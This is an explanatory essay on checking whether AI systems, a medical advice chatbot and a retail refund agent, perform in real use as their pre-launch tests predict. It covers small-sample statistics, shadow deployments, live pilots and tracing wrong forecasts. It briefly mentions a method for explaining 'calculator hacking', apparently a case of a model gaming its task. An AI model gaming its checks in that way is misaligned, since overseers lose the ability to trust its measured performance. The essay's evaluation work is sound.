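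Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 multiple-choice medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

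Simulated patients were little better at predicting how real people would do. The researchers had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real people. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. A scenario's difficulty for simulated patients was only weakly related to its difficulty for real people, and for naming conditions there was no relation.

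In the refund agent's assessment, a tester or an auditor model plays the customer, and both know what a refund request should contain. A real customer may not know that the order number matters, or may think "we have approved your return" means "we have paid you". Before launch, the assessor could give 50 people from outside the shop a broken kettle and a receipt, and ask them to get a refund from the agent. The score should depend on whether each person received the right amount and understood what would happen next, not on whether the agent's messages were correct.

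The trial's participants were healthy people reading a story, so they lacked the fear and first-hand knowledge of someone who is ill. The trial took place between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Newer models may ask better questions, but higher exam scores alone wouldn't show that they do.

Later evidence is thin. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers writes that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. A much larger Chinese trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, compared an AI chatbot with ordinary internet search. It enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but its results don't seem to be public yet.

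### Why roles are harder to validate

Neither OpenAI's study nor the medical trial began with a specialist's judgement that a system was fit for a particular job. Prunty and colleagues do match systems to jobs, but they checked their method only on simulated agents and did not observe their six real systems in use. Observing only six systems would have told them little about whether the method works.

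Suppose six agents go to work, and the correlation between their assessment scores and their later results is 0.7. Hiring psychologists would be delighted with that figure. To find its margin of error, statisticians first convert the correlation r to a scale on which the error is roughly the same size everywhere:

z = ½ · log((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

The 95% interval on this scale is z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of systems. For r = 0.7, z is 0.87. With six systems, the margin is 1.96 / √3, or 1.13, so z lies between −0.26 and 2.00. Converting back gives a correlation anywhere from −0.26 to 0.96, so the assessment might predict behaviour in use almost perfectly, or it might be slightly misleading. Nine systems with the same correlation would be barely enough to rule out zero. Thirty would narrow the interval to between 0.45 and 0.85, but few retailers will ever try that many refund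 agents.

Range restriction, which complicated the hiring studies, applies here too. If the retailer deploys the better-scoring half of a large group of agents, a correlation of 0.70 between scores and results across the whole group falls to about 0.51 among the deployed agents, the only ones whose results it can observe. Forecasts about single tasks have a similar problem. If the assessor warns that the agent mishandles mixed orders and the manager leaves those orders to staff, nobody finds out whether the warning was right.

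People may also disagree about what counts as a good result. Suppose the agent approves 10% more damage claims than the clerks did. The finance department sees a loss, while the marketing department sees customers who will come back, so they disagree about whether the assessor's forecast of "good performance" was right. The manager should therefore choose the measures when the assessor writes the forecast and prefer ones that staff can count, such as wrong amounts and unauthorised payments.

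The retailer may also switch to another agent before it has enough data to judge the current one. In OpenAI's study, the data for GPT-5.2 begin only 29 days after the data for GPT-5.1. If the retailer gets 500 over-limit requests a month, an agent that wrongly pays one in 1,000 of them has a 61% chance of making no such payment in its first month.

The retailer can still learn whether its tests are any good, because it can reuse them on later versions of the agent. If the same cases and scoring rules correctly forecast the error rates of three successive versions, the manager has a reason to trust the fourth forecast. This is weaker evidence than three unrelated successes, since successive versions share many of their faults. It also helps to check separate forecasts for ten or twenty kinds of error instead of a single score, as OpenAI did, provided that the retailer compares their accuracy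 with that of assuming the error rates will not change.

### Running the agent alongside staff

Some of these difficulties disappear if the agent works on real requests without affecting them. A clerk handles each request as usual, while the agent receives the same request and records what it would have paid and written. The agent makes no payments, and customers don't see its replies. This is called a shadow deployment in software engineering and a silent trial in medicine.

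The retailer can run every agent on its shortlist this way, including those that did badly in the assessment, so it sees how rejected agents would have done. All the agents get the same requests in the same week, which removes seasonal differences. The agent can also attempt the mixed orders that staff will keep handling, so the retailer can check whether the assessor's warning about them was justified.

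The clerks must not see the agent's answer before they decide, or they may follow it. Where the answers differ, a senior clerk works out the correct result without knowing which answer is the agent's. The senior clerk should also check a random sample of the cases where the answers agree, because the clerk and the agent may have misread the same policy.

Only requests where the agent was right and the clerk wrong, or the reverse, show which is more accurate. Suppose that in 2,000 requests, the agent alone was wrong 70 times and the clerk alone 50 times. The difference of 20 could be due to chance (p = 0.07), so the retailer would need more requests before it could say that the clerks are more accurate.

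A shadow deployment also misses some problems. The customer replies only to the clerk, so the deployment tests only the agent's next step, as OpenAI's simulation does. A shadow deployment would have missed most of what went wrong in the medical trial. Dishonest customers also can't probe the agent for weaknesses, because they don't know it exists. The agent still reads real customers' records, so the retailer needs a legal basis for that access and a technical barrier that stops the agent from sending anything out.

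The retailer should follow the shadow deployment with a small live pilot, in which the agent answers a randomly chosen tenth of plain returns and clerks handle the rest. Because the split is random, a difference in repeat contacts or complaints between the two groups probably comes from the agent. The assessor should issue a separate forecast for each stage, since an agent can match its forecast in the shadow deployment but miss it in the pilot, where customers reply to it.

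### Tracing a wrong forecast

Suppose the assessor forecast 60 wrong refunds for the first month, with a range from 40 to 85, and staff find 150. An engineer can investigate the gap with OpenAI's method for explaining calculator hacking. The engineer takes the real requests customers sent that month, restores the records to their earlier state and runs the agent on those requests in the test environment.

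If the agent again makes about 150 errors, the test environment is sound, and either the requests have changed or the original sample was unrepresentative. The assessor should then draw new cases from the recent log. If the agent makes only about 60 errors on the same requests, the test environment differs from the live system. For instance, the live payment tool may be slower, so the agent gives up waiting and pays twice. In that case, more test cases wouldn't have helped, and every other result from that environment is in doubt, including the finding that the agent never broke the $200 limit.
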